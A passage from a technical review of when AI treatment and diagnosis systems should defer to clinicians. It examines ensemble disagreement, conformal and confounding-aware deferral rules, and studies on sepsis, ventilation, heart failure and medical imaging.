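Qin and colleagues present the 1,620 labels as a sign of data efficiency. But the method with the lowest query rate can collect the most labels only if it runs for longer or gets labels from another source. At the implied run lengths, the 1,000 cases before the age shift would make up 8% of the longest run and 26% of the shortest, so the query rates being compared would average over different mixtures of patients.

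The hand-written simulator would allow a much more direct test. From each patient's state, the researchers could try all five treatments, follow each one to the end and find the best. They could then count how often the system's recommendation was wrong and check whether the coefficient of variation was higher in those cases.

### Deferring now or later

Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, did test whether handing over decisions improves outcomes. Their method compares two plans for each decision. In one, the expert decides now. In the other, the AI decides now. Both plans allow for deferrals at later steps, so the comparison shows what is lost by waiting one step. The system defers if

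P( value if the AI decides now < value if the expert decides now − c ) > τ

where *c* is the cost of a deferral and τ is a threshold. To estimate the probability, the method samples many plausible models of how patients respond to treatment, all consistent with the records. Suppose it samples 20 models, and in 14 of them the expert's decision is better by more than *c*. The probability is then 0.7, and with τ = 0.5 the system defers.

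The sampled models serve as an ensemble, but the rule uses them differently from a rule based on spread. The system would defer if all 20 models predicted that the expert would do better, even though the spread could be close to zero. It would not defer if the models gave widely different predictions of the patient's prospects but all predicted that the AI's choice would be better. The rule needs a model of what the expert would do, which Joshi and colleagues estimate from the expert's recorded decisions.

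They tested the method in four settings:

- The toy problem has eight states and lasts 15 steps. One state costs 5 points, all others earn 1, and the AI tends to choose actions that lead to the bad state. The effects of the two actions swap partway through.
- The diabetes test uses a simulator of type 1 diabetes with ten adolescent patients. During each simulated day, the patient's physiology gradually changes into that of another patient. A trained policy with some random choices stands in for the clinician.
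- The first HIV test uses records of 32,960 patients. Deferring means switching to the second-line drugs that guidelines recommend when the virus may have become resistant.
- The second HIV test defers to a first-line therapy that clinical collaborators specified for a different subtype of the virus.

| Test | AI alone | Expert alone | With deferral | Share deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy problem | −1.8 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 51% |
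| Diabetes | 13.2 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 40% |
| HIV, first test | 5.8 | 14.1 | 14.8 | 34% |
| HIV, second test | 3.3 | 5.6 | 8.8 | 46% |

The combination scored higher than the expert alone in every test, while the expert made at most about half of the decisions. This was possible because the AI was better in some states and the expert in others. In the first HIV test, the intervals for the combination and the expert overlap, so the clear gain there is the expert's smaller workload. The HIV values have to be estimates from models of the records, since nobody knows how those patients would have fared on other drugs.

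Looking ahead mattered when harm took time to appear. A version that took into account only the next reward got its best score on the toy problem, 5.6, by deferring every time, which reproduces the expert's policy. In the first HIV test, it deferred 53% of decisions, more than the full method, but scored only 9.7. In the diabetes simulator, where a dose soon affects blood glucose, it did about as well as the full method. An older method that treats each decision separately deferred only 1% of the diabetes decisions and scored −15.2, well below the AI alone.

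Joshi and colleagues came closer to measuring what disagreement adds by repeating the tests with a single sampled model, which treats the estimated response to treatment as certain. On the toy problem the score hardly changed, and in the diabetes simulator it fell only from 36.9 to 36.7, with fewer deferrals. In the first HIV test it dropped from 14.8 to 9.3, although the system deferred more often, and in the second from 8.8 to 6.5. Using several models therefore helped most on the real HIV records, where the patients' states are more complex and the data sparser.

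In one example from the toy problem and one from the diabetes simulator, uncertainty about the model made up only about 1% of the total variance in the outcome at the first deferral, and the rest was chance. The system deferred mainly because it predicted that the expert would do better, so a rule that deferred only when the models disagreed might have missed these cases.

### Asking for advice during training

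Researchers outside medicine have built many programs that ask an expert for help when uncertain. Most of these programs ask during training and then work alone, so experiments with them test whether asking is a good way to learn.

Abouelazm and colleagues trained a simulated car to cross intersections that had no traffic lights. The expert was the simulator's traffic controller, which had information about every vehicle. The car's system sent a request for advice when its ensemble disagreement was high compared with recent values, or when the predicted outcome of its chosen action varied widely by chance. A budget capped the share of training steps in which it could get advice. The paper reports these budgets but not the number of requests.

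| Advice | Budget | Success, dense traffic | Reward | Success, densest traffic | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.0% | 0.55 | 55.3% | 0.33 |
| One step at a time | 50% | 67.3% | 0.54 | 52.7% | 0.30 |
| Five steps at a time | 25% | 69.4% | 0.51 | 57.7% | 0.31 |
| Five steps at a time | 50% | 73.5% | 0.59 | 60.7% | 0.36 |
| Five steps at a time | 75% | 64.2% | 0.51 | 47.1% | 0.24 |

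Advice about a single step barely helped. When the car followed the expert for five steps and then drove alone for at least five, it could learn a whole manoeuvre, and its success rate rose by 5 to 7 percentage points. With a budget of 75%, it did worse than with no advice, which the researchers attribute to relying too much on the expert. The standard deviations are mostly between 3 and 9 percentage points, so the gains are not much larger than the variation between runs.

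The experiment can't separate the value of the signal from the value of the advice, because no car received the same amount of advice at random times. Sahir, Das and colleagues (2022) included that comparison in *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their programs learned five Atari video games with a limited budget of advice from a trained player. To measure uncertainty, they ran one network 100 times, switching off a random fifth of its units each time, and computed the variance of the Q-values. This substitute for an ensemble takes less computation. One program received advice when its uncertainty was high, another received it from the start until the budget ran out, and a third received it at random times. The table gives their average scores over all of training.

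| Game | No advice | Early advice | Random advice | Advice when uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 770 | 819 | 833 | 820 |
| Freeway | 20.4 | 21.9 | 19.5 | 21.4 |
| Pong | −7.1 | −3.6 | −4.2 | −4.1 |
| Q*bert | 1,463 | 780 | 1,232 | 874 |
| Seaquest | 2,382 | 3,740 | 2,762 | 3,739 |

Asking when uncertain did about as well as asking early, which requires no measure of uncertainty. It clearly beat random advice in Freeway and Seaquest but did worse in Q\*bert, where every kind of advice lowered the average score. Reusing advice helped more. Programs that learned to imitate the trained player, and followed the imitation in familiar situations, averaged about 2 points in Pong. But Sahir and colleagues found no significant difference between two such programs, only one of which used its own uncertainty to decide when to ask.

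These results are limited evidence about deferral after training. A system early in training is uncertain almost everywhere, so the timing of its questions may not matter much. A trained clinical system should be right most of the time and has to identify the cases where it is wrong. The driving study has one test closer to this situation, in which the trained car braked to a stop whenever the outcome of its chosen action looked unusually variable. Success rose from 73.5% to 76.1% in dense traffic and from 60.7% to 67.2% in the densest. But this variability is an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, and the braking rule did not use disagreement between ensemble members.

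### Does disagreement follow error?

The task-rejection test by Zanger and colleagues resembles deferral more closely, because a fully trained program rejects some tasks before attempting them. Rejecting tasks by ensemble disagreement worked better than rejecting them at random on every grid size. On the smallest grid, the average return was 5.5 with random rejection, 8.7 when the program rejected the tasks with the most disagreement among 3 members, and 10.6 with 35 members. Going from 15 to 35 members made almost no difference on that grid, but raised the return from 6.1 to 6.5 on the largest. The test doesn't count what happens to the rejected tasks, whereas a hospital still has to treat the patients its system refers.

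Each ensemble member in that test was the sum of a trained network and a fixed random network. The trained network learns to cancel the random one where there are data. Elsewhere, some of the random network's output remains, so the members disagree.

In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) trained an ensemble of ten networks on points in separate clusters along a line. The networks agreed closely in the gaps between the clusters, although they had no data there. Adding an ordinary fixed random network to each member didn't help, but a different kind of random function, which varies more from place to place, kept their predictions different in the gaps. A hospital with many records of mild and severe illness but few in between could have the same problem. Its ensemble members might agree about the patients in the middle because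 they all draw a similar line between the two groups.

The fixed random part causes another difficulty when the networks learn Q-values. If *g* is the fixed part, the trained part in effect learns from the reward

r + γ g(s′, a′) − g(s, a)

and the two added terms have nothing to do with the patient or the task. They act as noise, and each update passes the noise back to earlier states. Diaz-Bone and colleagues therefore trained separate networks for the average value and for the uncertainty. On a task in which a cart has to swing up a pole and balance it, the new method's uncertainty correlated more closely with the true errors in value than that of standard training. It was also better at recognising unfamiliar states. Both results held for several settings of the random function, but the comparison covers only this one task. It does show that the usefulness of disagreement can depend on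 the training method, even with the same data.

Vakalis used rank correlation to measure the relation between disagreement and error in models that predict how a simulated robot will move. The correlation is 1 if ranking the cases by disagreement gives the same order as ranking them by error, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. For five models that differed in their random start, the correlation was 0.678 when the robot behaved much as in the training data, but 0.027, indistinguishable from zero, when it moved at random. In a follow-up test that varied the starting situation and the later actions separately, the correlation weakened as either became less familiar.

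Two other designs, with three models each, had correlations of 0.776 and 0.417 over a range of familiar and unfamiliar situations. The table gives a rough idea of what these numbers mean in practice. It shows how many of the largest 8% of errors a system would catch by querying the 13% of cases with the most disagreement, assuming that disagreement and error follow a joint normal distribution.

| Models and situation | Rank correlation | Largest errors caught |
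|---|---|---|
| Second design, mixed situations | 0.776 | about 69% |
| First design, familiar behaviour | 0.678 | about 58% |
| Third design, mixed situations | 0.417 | about 36% |
| First design, random actions | 0.027 | about 14% |
| Queries at random | 0 | 13% |

Disagreement could still help detect unfamiliar situations despite the near-zero correlation. If it is higher on average for random actions than for familiar ones, a threshold would refer many of the unfamiliar cases. But the clinician could not use it to tell which of those cases had the worst predictions. The study measures errors in the models' internal coding of predicted images of the robot, and a large error of this kind need not lead to a wrong decision.

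Vakalis offers a clue to why the models fail away from the training data. Under both kinds of behaviour, the predicted futures were too similar, and they drifted towards situations from the training data and away from what happened. If all the models wrongly predict that an unusual case will develop like familiar ones, they will tend to agree. The study doesn't establish that this causes the weak correlation.

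One possible fix is to combine disagreement with a measure of how far a case lies from the training data. Giving the two equal weight slightly improved the ranking of errors for the first design. When Vakalis applied the same formula to the other two designs, the ranking got worse, with correlations falling from 0.776 to 0.756 and from 0.417 to 0.388. Developers who add such a correction to a clinical system would have to retest it whenever they change the type of model.

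## Studies of recorded hospital treatment

In these studies, developers train a policy on past hospital records and compare its recommendations with what clinicians did. No patient is treated on the policy's recommendation, so the developers have to infer how patients would have fared under it. They can use the records to find the patients on whom an ensemble's members disagree, but it is much harder to tell whether the ensemble's recommendations for those patients are wrong.

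### Estimating the value of an untried policy

Importance weighting is one way to evaluate a new policy. It uses the patients whose recorded treatments match the policy's recommendations, and gives more weight to matches that were unlikely. If clinicians chose the recommended treatment half the time at each of ten decisions, only one patient in 1,024 would match throughout, and that patient would count 1,024 times. The result would depend on about 13 patients in a dataset of 13,000.

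The weights also depend on how likely clinicians were to choose each treatment, which is not recorded. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical decision making under uncertainty*, point out that neural networks can predict clinicians' choices about equally well and still assign them very different probabilities. If one network puts the chance of the recommended dose at 10% and another at 5%, the same patient counts 10 times with the first and 20 times with the second. Wu and colleagues therefore combine many networks. In tests that included doses of the blood thinners heparin and warfarin, this reduced the variance of the evaluation by 30% and its error rate by 25%. They do not use the ensemble to decide when to ask a clinician.

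Nanayakkara and colleagues explain how importance weighting can favour a terrible policy. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 patients are critically ill. Clinicians treat all 200, and 100 of them die. They leave the other 800 untreated, and 16 of those die. A policy of never treating anyone matches the clinicians' decisions only for the 800 milder cases, so the critically ill patients drop out of the calculation and the policy's estimated survival is 98%, compared with 88% under the clinicians.

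Developers can instead learn Q-values for the new policy from the records. This avoids extreme weights, but the estimates depend on extrapolation where there are few records, and confounding affects them as much as it affects the policy. Zhao recommends using at least two kinds of estimator and reporting the share of decisions that fall outside reliable support. Estimators that agree may still share a false assumption, as the members of an ensemble can.

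### Four sepsis systems

Much of this research builds on the AI Clinician, a 2018 system by Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues. It sorted intensive-care patients with sepsis into clusters and learned which of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses to recommend for each cluster. Later researchers added estimates of how well the hospital records support such recommendations.

Sonabend-W, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Expert-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Offline Policy Learning and Evaluation*, made the physicians' usual treatment the default. Their method samples many models of how patients respond to treatment, all plausible given the records. Half of the models vote on the best treatment, and the other half test it against the treatment that physicians most often chose for patients in the same state. The system departs from the physicians' choice only if the share of test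 models that rate that choice higher is below a limit α. With 250 test models and α = 0.05, at most 12 may rate it higher.

They applied the method to 12,991 patients, each with ten decisions four hours apart, and grouped the patients' states into 1,000 clusters. In one rare state, the models' values for the two treatments almost completely overlapped, so the system kept the physicians' choice. In one common state, the values were precise enough that the system departed from the physicians' choice at every α they tried. Overall, the system hardly deviated from the physicians, and most of the other methods, which deviated more freely, had lower estimated values. The researchers concluded that these data offered no way to improve on the physicians. The estimates came from the same kind of sampled models, so any missing factor that influenced both treatment and survival would affect them too.

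*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) used data from 21,189 intensive-care stays, with patient states grouped into 200 clusters and treatments into 30 combinations of doses. The study resampled the patients 100 times and learned a new table of Q-values each time, which took minutes because the table has only 6,000 entries. The system shows the clinician every treatment whose value is not significantly below that of the best one, and marks treatments that never occurred in that state. This method excluded most of the treatments clinicians had given. The system shows more alternatives when the best treatment's value is very uncertain.

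By this test, 69.9% of the clinicians' recorded decisions were inferior to the recommendation with 99% confidence. That confidence is misleading because the test treats the 100 resamples as independent observations. If the values are normally distributed and the correction for multiple testing covers the 30 treatments in a state, a gap of about half a standard deviation is enough to reject a treatment. At that gap, the rejected treatment still has the higher value in about 36% of random pairings. With 1,000 resamples of the same patient data, a gap of about 0.16 standard deviations would be enough. Sonabend-W and colleagues avoid this problem because the share of models that favour a treatment does not move towards 0% or 100% simply because they sample more models.

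Another result suggests that the values themselves were wrong. A policy of giving every patient no vasopressor and at most 100 mL of fluid per four hours scored about as well as the clinicians. Liu and colleagues explain that healthier patients receive less treatment and survive more often, so if a cluster mixes them with sicker patients, less treatment looks better for everyone in it. Liu and colleagues reduced the mixing by building the clusters from the combinations of measurements most closely related to treatment and outcome, but some remained. They acknowledge that the bootstrap cannot detect this kind of bias. The share of rejected decisions fell to 64.0% when they added a reward for short-term improvement.

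Festor and colleagues examined uncertainty more directly. They first trained a program to cross a seven-by-seven grid after removing 99% of the moves that started in the central square from its training data. Epistemic uncertainty was high in that square, as it should be. They then applied the method to sepsis records with 752 states and 25 treatments, or 18,800 combinations. High epistemic uncertainty occurred only in states with few visits. According to the text, these are visits in the hospital data, but according to the plot's caption, they are simulated visits under the learned policy. The difference matters because a state that the policy often reaches may be rare in the records. The researchers present the work as a proof of concept.

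Nanayakkara and colleagues compared the distributions of outcomes that their 25 networks predicted. Their uncertainty score is the average divergence between each network's distribution and a reference distribution, such as the ensemble's average. The score was higher for patients who later died than for survivors, and it rose as death approached and fell as survivors neared discharge. It was also higher for patients whose measurements were unusual in the data, which fits Festor and colleagues' result.

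The score then enters a formula for ranking treatments:

preference = β × (scaled Q-value) + (1 − β) × (clinicians' probability) − λ × (uncertainty)

The clinician sets β, the weight on the model rather than past practice, and λ, the penalty for uncertainty. For the sepsis patient with mean scores of 6.0 for fluid and 6.4 for the vasopressor, the scaled Q-values are 0.40 and 0.60 if these are the only options. If clinicians choose fluid 70% of the time, and the uncertainty scores are 0.05 for fluid and 0.5 for the vasopressor, then at β = 0.8 without a penalty, the vasopressor scores 0.54 and fluid 0.46. Raising λ to 0.2 puts fluid ahead, with 0.45 to the vasopressor's 0.44. The formula always produces a recommendation, so when uncertainty is high, the system shifts towards a more familiar treatment and no one is alerted that the case is difficult.

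| System | States | Treatments | Effect of high uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonabend-W and colleagues | 1,000 clusters | 25 | Keeps the physicians' usual treatment |
| Liu and colleagues | 200 clusters | 30 | Shows more acceptable treatments |
| Festor and colleagues | 752 clusters | 25 | Lowers a confidence score on the screen (proposed) |
| Nanayakkara and colleagues | 41 measurements | 9 | Lowers a treatment's rank |

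None of the four systems sends a query, but their results are relevant to query rules because they show that uncertainty is high in rare states and, in Nanayakkara and colleagues' data, in patients close to death. This is a useful check that the signal works as intended, but a count of similar patients would also identify rare states, and an organ-failure score would also rise before death. To show that the signal finds wrong treatments, researchers would have to find that, among equally rare and equally sick patients, recommendations with higher uncertainty are wrong more often, and the records do not identify which recommendations were errors.

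### When the ensemble agrees against the clinicians

In Nanayakkara and colleagues' most striking result, the networks agreed on a treatment that clinicians often did not give. For patients who later died, the system recommended vasopressors more and more consistently as death approached, while clinicians gave them only about 40% of the time on average, and much less in the last ten hours. To check whether this depended on a few networks, the researchers built voting agents that give a vasopressor only if at least a chosen percentage of the networks recommend it. The pattern remained similar with these agents, and also when the researchers changed the learning algorithm or how often training used records from dying patients.

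The votes show that the recommendation does not depend much on which patients were in each sample, but not whether it is right. Clinicians may have given too little treatment, or they may have stopped because the family had decided against further intervention, a decision the data do not record. One would expect such decisions to produce a drop like the one in the last ten hours. Nanayakkara and colleagues do not conclude that the physicians were wrong.

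Whether a query rule would refer these cases to a clinician depends on how it measures disagreement. The predicted outcomes varied most between networks for patients near death, so a rule based on that variation might well refer them. A rule based on votes probably would not, since the networks agreed on the vasopressor. The networks did disagree about whether to give fluid to some less sick survivors, but for stable patients the values of the treatments were close together, because the system decides every hour and can usually correct a poor choice an hour later. A voting rule could therefore take up clinicians' time with choices that hardly matter while failing to refer a dying patient.

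### Ventilator settings and a guarantee about past practice

A mechanical ventilator that pushes too much air into the lungs can injure them. Eghbali and colleagues developed ConformalDQN to recommend three ventilator settings: the volume of each breath, the pressure that remains in the lungs between breaths, and the share of oxygen in the air. Each setting has seven levels, which gives 343 combinations. They used the records of 29,270 patients and split each patient's ventilation, up to 72 hours, into four-hour windows.

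The system has one network that estimates Q-values and another that estimates how likely clinicians were to choose each combination. Conformal prediction on 2,927 patients held out from training sets a minimum for this probability. The system then recommends the combination with the highest Q-value among those above the minimum.

Eghbali and colleagues estimate that 83.9% of patients would survive for 90 days under this policy, compared with 74.9% under the physicians and 81.7% under an earlier system called DeepVent. They learned Q-values for each policy from the records and converted them to survival rates, using the rates observed among patients with similar values. This conversion may account for part of the gain. If the evaluation does not discount the final reward of +1 for survival or −1 for death, a mean value of *v* corresponds to a survival rate of (1 + *v*)/2. The reported means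 of 0.639 for the policy and 0.491 for the physicians then give 82.0% and 74.6%, a gain of 7.4 percentage points instead of 9.0. Both calculations assume that the records include every reason why sicker patients received different settings.

Training may not have optimized the policy mainly for 90-day survival. It used a discount factor of 0.75, so a reward seven windows (28 hours) in the future counts for about 13% of its full value. The system also receives smaller rewards when a severity score improves, and these can easily outweigh a distant survival reward.

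The conformal guarantee covers how often the permitted set contains the clinicians' actual choice. In the best configuration, the error level was 15%, so the set should contain that choice in at least 85% of windows, assuming that new windows resemble the calibration ones. The guarantee does not cover survival or the combination that the system picks from the set. Suppose the minimum probability is 4%, and clinicians chose one combination 60% of the time and another 5% of the time. Both are in the set, and the system recommends the rarer one if its Q-value is higher, even if that value is badly wrong.

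The rule gives the least protection where clinicians' behaviour is hardest to predict. If clinicians spread their choices evenly over 50 combinations, each has a probability of 2% and none reaches the minimum. ConformalDQN then drops the restriction and picks the combination with the highest Q-value from all 343. An empty set would be a natural point to query an expert, since it means that past practice offers no clear precedent. The developers could add this query without retraining either network.

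Eghbali and colleagues also tested both models on data from 5,942 unusual patients, each with at least one initial measurement in the top or bottom 1%. The standard Q-network's average value estimates for these patients were above 1, the highest possible return without intermediate rewards, while ConformalDQN's stayed below 1. This shows that ConformalDQN avoids impossible estimates, but not that its recommendations for these patients were sound.

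### Deferring when the effect is unclear

In *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*, Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025) take a causal approach, comparing the effects of two treatments. They propose that a system should defer when clinicians almost always gave similar patients the same treatment, because the records then contain little information about the alternative. They would also have it defer when the interval for the treatment's effect includes zero, since the treatment might help or harm. The interval can allow for both limited data and hidden causes.

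These rules refer different patients than a rule based on ensemble spread would. The table shows four invented patients. The effect is the change in survival from a drug, in percentage points. The system widens the range of the members' estimates by 3 points at each end to allow for hidden causes. The spread rule refers a patient to an expert when the standard deviation of the members' estimates exceeds 3 points.

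| Patient | Similar patients who got the drug | Members' range | Widened range | Spread rule | Causal rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5 to 25 | 2 to 28 | Asks | Recommend the drug |
| B | 50% | 1.5 to 2.5 | −1.5 to 5.5 | Keeps the case | Defer |
| C | 2% | 7 to 9 | 4 to 12 | Keeps the case | Defer |
| D | 50% | −10 to 12 | −13 to 15 | Asks | Defer |

For patient A, the members disagree about the size of the benefit but not its direction, so a query is unlikely to change the treatment. Patient B's small benefit could come entirely from a hidden cause. Patient C resembles very few people who received the drug, but the members happen to extrapolate in the same way. Gutman and colleagues add that deferring patients like C has little downside, because clinicians already treat them consistently and rarely need advice.

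One study applied its framework to patients with heart failure whose kidneys began to fail in hospital. Diuretics relieve the congestion caused by heart failure but can reduce blood flow to the kidneys, and no clear guideline covers the choice of dose. The system recommends one of two treatments, either a lower dose or a dose that is the same or higher. Of 530 test patients, 461 had enough similar patients who had received each treatment (another passage in the paper gives 481). Of these, 139 were excluded because the treatment's effect was too uncertain. The system would therefore defer the decision for 35% or 39% of the test patients, depending on which count is right.

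The researchers used a single estimate of each effect, without a statistical interval, and allowed for a small amount of hidden confounding. They deferred the 139 patients because that much confounding could reverse the recommendation, a risk that an ensemble would miss. Disagreement between models played no part in these deferrals.

Gutman and colleagues also tested a "Consensus" policy, which is close to disagreement-based deferral. It recommends a treatment only if several types of model, such as linear regression and boosted decision trees, favour the same one. The outcome was how far kidney function returned to its level at admission.

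| Policy | Estimated recovery of kidney function |
|---|---|
| Clinicians' recorded decisions | 22.1% |
| Consensus, otherwise defer | 33.9% |
| Average of the models | 35.2% |
| Lower dose for everyone | 37.6% |
| Boosted decision trees alone | 40.9% |
| Ridge regression alone | 45.8% |

By this estimate, deferring when the models disagreed was no better than averaging them. The same was true in a simulation based on these patients, where the researchers knew the true effects. On a scale where lower is better, Consensus scored −0.44 and the average −0.45, compared with −0.08 for the clinicians and −0.52 for the best possible policy. The calculation assumes that clinicians treat deferred patients exactly as they did before. If the models do better than the clinicians even on cases where the models disagree with each other, every deferral worsens the score, so the result depends on the simulated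 clinicians as well as on the signal.

There are other reasons for caution about the figures for the real patients. The two best models did not significantly outperform the simple policy of lowering everyone's dose. That policy had a higher estimated rate of readmission for heart failure, so kidney recovery alone is not enough to choose between them. The models' estimates of individual effects were also only weakly correlated. Under the framework, this is a warning that the estimates may be invalid, possibly because of unobserved confounding.

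### How much hidden confounding to allow for

No test on the records can show that they include every relevant cause, so confounding-aware systems assume a limit on how much is missing. Ghoummaid and Shalit (2024), in *When to Act and When to Ask*, use the marginal sensitivity model. It compares the odds that a patient received the treatment, given only the recorded information, with the odds given the hidden cause as well. The two may differ by at most a factor of Λ:

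1/Λ ≤ (odds with the hidden cause) / (odds from the records) ≤ Λ

At Λ = 1 there is no hidden confounding. In the invented hospital where physicians gave a vasopressor to 80% of frail patients and 20% of the others, half of all recorded patients received it, so the recorded odds of treatment were 1. The true odds were 4 for frail patients and 1/4 for the rest. An analyst who knew about frailty would therefore set Λ to 4.

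With this limit, each survival rate becomes a range. Since half the patients received the drug, each treated patient would normally stand for two. At Λ = 4, a treated patient may stand for between 1.25 and 5 patients, as long as the average stays at 2. Giving the survivors as much weight as these limits allow produces the highest possible survival rate, and giving them as little as allowed produces the lowest. The same calculation applies to untreated patients.

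| Λ | Survival with the drug | Survival without it | Effect, in points | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 72% | −14 | Advise against the drug |
| 1.1 | 56% to 60% | 71% to 73% | −17 to −11 | Advise against the drug |
| 1.5 | 48% to 65% | 65% to 77% | −28 to 0 | Defer |
| 4 | 36% to 74% | 45% to 83% | −46 to 29 | Defer |

The drug actually raises survival by 10 points, so the advice in the first two rows is wrong. Gutman and colleagues' allowance for hidden confounding was about 1.1, which would be too small for this hospital. At Λ = 4 the range includes the true effect, but it is so wide that the system could hardly ever make a recommendation. Clinicians who know what the records leave out therefore have to choose Λ.

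The records directly show the result of deferral, an advantage the recommendation lacks. In this hospital, 65% of patients survive when physicians decide. If the system withheld the drug from everyone, only 60% would survive. Deferring would save five more patients in a hundred, because the physicians can see who is frail. Giving everyone the drug would save another five, but the records are not enough to establish this.

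*When to Act and When to Ask* takes this further by training the deferral rule itself. It learns where the human expert tends to do better and assigns each choice a loss that remains valid up to the assumed amount of confounding. *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning* (Gao and Yin, 2025) uses the same sensitivity model, and its method also chooses between human decision-makers with different expertise. In *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding* (2026), Li, Liu and colleagues make deferral more likely as the overlap between the ranges for the possible outcomes grows. In the invented hospital, the ranges are far apart at Λ = 1.1 and overlap heavily at Λ = 4. Li, Liu and colleagues tested their method on synthetic and partly synthetic data. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) gives a more general theory of treatment policies that can decline to choose, and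 applies it to improving safely on an existing policy and to handling changes in the patient population.

*Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (2021) directly compares deferral based on ordinary model uncertainty, on sensitivity to hidden confounding, and on both together. It uses the characteristics of real infants from a health programme and hides one that affects both treatment and outcome. The outcomes are simulated, so the researchers could count wrong recommendations as they deferred more cases. Both sources of uncertainty mattered for reducing errors. *B-Learner* (2023) repeats the experiment with another way of estimating the intervals for the treatment effect, and recommends a treatment only if the interval excludes zero.

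This is better evidence about errors than the sepsis studies, because the right answers are known. It supports using model uncertainty as one part of a deferral rule and gives a reason not to rely on uncertainty alone. But the outcomes were simulated, and the researchers chose which variable to hide. A hospital does not know how many relevant variables its records lack, or how strongly they affect treatment.

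### The distance from records to patients

All five intensive-care systems, four for sepsis and one for ventilation, were trained on versions of a single database, MIMIC, which comes from one medical centre in Boston. In two of them, uncertainty was highest in rare states, but the second result does not replicate the first at another hospital, and local habits and gaps in record-keeping could affect both. The heart failure study also used records from only one medical centre, though a different one.

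Zhao reviewed reinforcement learning in healthcare in 2026 and found many learned policies but few tests of whether they improve care. Most studies of acute care use one or two intensive-care databases and report estimated returns or agreement with clinicians. Zhao arranges the evidence as a ladder. The first three rungs are formulating the problem in a clinically sensible way, checking whether the records can support the comparison, and estimating the policy's value. Above them are stress tests, prospective studies and monitoring after deployment. The studies of recorded treatment are on the lower rungs.

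Zhao also objects that many studies measure uncertainty without specifying what a system should do when it is high. The system could recommend a treatment, defer, collect more information or restrict the available treatments, and each choice needs its own test. Methods that keep a policy close to past data reduce statistical errors, but Zhao does not think this proves the policy is clinically safe.

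The next step that puts no patient at risk is a silent trial, in which the system runs on current patients but clinicians do not see its output. Researchers could store each recommendation and its disagreement score before the outcome is known. Specialists with access to the full case, including facts missing from the database, could then judge a sample of recommendations without seeing the scores. If they judged recommendations unsafe more often when disagreement was high than when it was low, among equally sick patients, that would be direct evidence that disagreement helps identify unsafe recommendations. The sample would also have to include cases on which all the ensemble members agreed, because reviewing only referred cases could not reveal errors that all the members share.

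## Tests on diagnostic tasks with known answers

A biopsy can show whether a thyroid nodule was malignant, regardless of what a program predicted or what treatment followed. Researchers can therefore count a diagnostic system's errors among the cases it does not refer to experts, which they cannot do for treatment decisions using hospital records.

However, results on diagnosis may not carry over to treatment values. The spread of a Q-ensemble depends partly on whether its members train towards shared or independent targets, a choice that does not arise with fixed diagnostic labels. A treatment system also lacks the simple measure of confidence that a diagnostic system gets from a single network. If a well-calibrated network gives a disease a probability of 50%, its diagnosis will be wrong for about half of such patients, so the probability alone shows that the diagnosis is unreliable. A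 Q-value of 0 on the ±15 scale corresponds to an even chance of survival, but the recommended treatment may still be the best one available.

### Learning when to defer

The 2022 learning-to-defer system by Liu and colleagues trains 50 networks for each diagnosis. Another network makes the final decision from their 50 probabilities and two entropy scores. The researchers compared the system with a single network that could also defer. The table shows how many patients each had to defer to reach the same F1 score, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive diagnoses that are correct.

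| Diagnosis | F1 without deferral | F1 on kept patients | Deferred by single network | Deferred by ensemble system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, from discharge summaries | 0.74 | 0.88 | 55% | 38% |
| Any comorbidity, from structured records | 0.70 | 0.82 | 54% | 49% |
| Fluid around the lung, from X-rays | 0.84 | 0.96 | 69% | 36% |
| Collapsed lung, from X-rays | 0.63 | 0.84 | 75% | 51% |

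The ensemble system needed fewer deferrals in every test, but the comparison does not show that disagreement was the reason. Averaging 50 networks usually improves the diagnoses themselves, and the final network can also override the ensemble.

Liu and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of disagreement with a simpler method, which deferred a patient when the 50 networks' votes were sufficiently divided. For heart attacks, it did almost as well as the full system, reaching an F1 score of about 0.90 by deferring 51% of patients rather than 49%. For comorbidities, the networks voted unanimously on 86% of patients, so the method could defer at most 14%. Deferring those patients raised the F1 score only from 0.70 to 0.73. On the chest X-rays, all 50 networks voted the same way for every patient, so they shared every wrong diagnosis and no threshold on the votes could have caught any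 of them.

The networks' probabilities for the X-rays did differ, but the second entropy score measures these differences poorly. It sums −p log p over the networks, where p is each network's probability of disease. The score is therefore zero when half the networks give a probability of 0 and half give 1, and highest when all 50 agree on 0.37. A threshold on this score did not improve the X-ray results either. The final network probably succeeded because it received all the probabilities and learned from known diagnoses which patterns went with which answers.

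In *DEGRE*, Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues (2026) also trained a small network to decide when to reject a case. The network learns from images with known diagnoses to predict whether the ensemble is wrong. Across twelve sets of medical images, it reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve by an average of 68.2% compared with a threshold on the ensemble's mean confidence.

The paper attributes this partly to disagreement and describes one of the network's two inputs as variance, but its formula for that input is the entropy of the average prediction. Suppose five members all give a disease a probability of 0.7 for one patient, but give 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 for another. Both averages are 0.7, so the confidence is 0.7 and the entropy is 0.88 bits in each case. The rejection network therefore receives the same inputs for both patients, although the members agree about the first and are sharply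 divided about the second. With only two possible diagnoses, the entropy can be calculated from the confidence, so it adds no information.

Some of the gains were also measured on very few images. For bleeding on head scans, the reported percentages imply 30 test images, of which the ensemble got three wrong. With a five-member ensemble, the learned rule rejected two images and the confidence threshold rejected five, and each caught one error. On a larger set of brain scans, the learned rule rejected 24 images, including nine failures by the paper's count, while the confidence threshold rejected 15, including eight failures. The learned rule therefore required nine extra reviews to catch one more failure. Its much smaller area under the curve shows that it ranked these images better overall, but at the chosen thresholds a clinician would have noticed little benefit.

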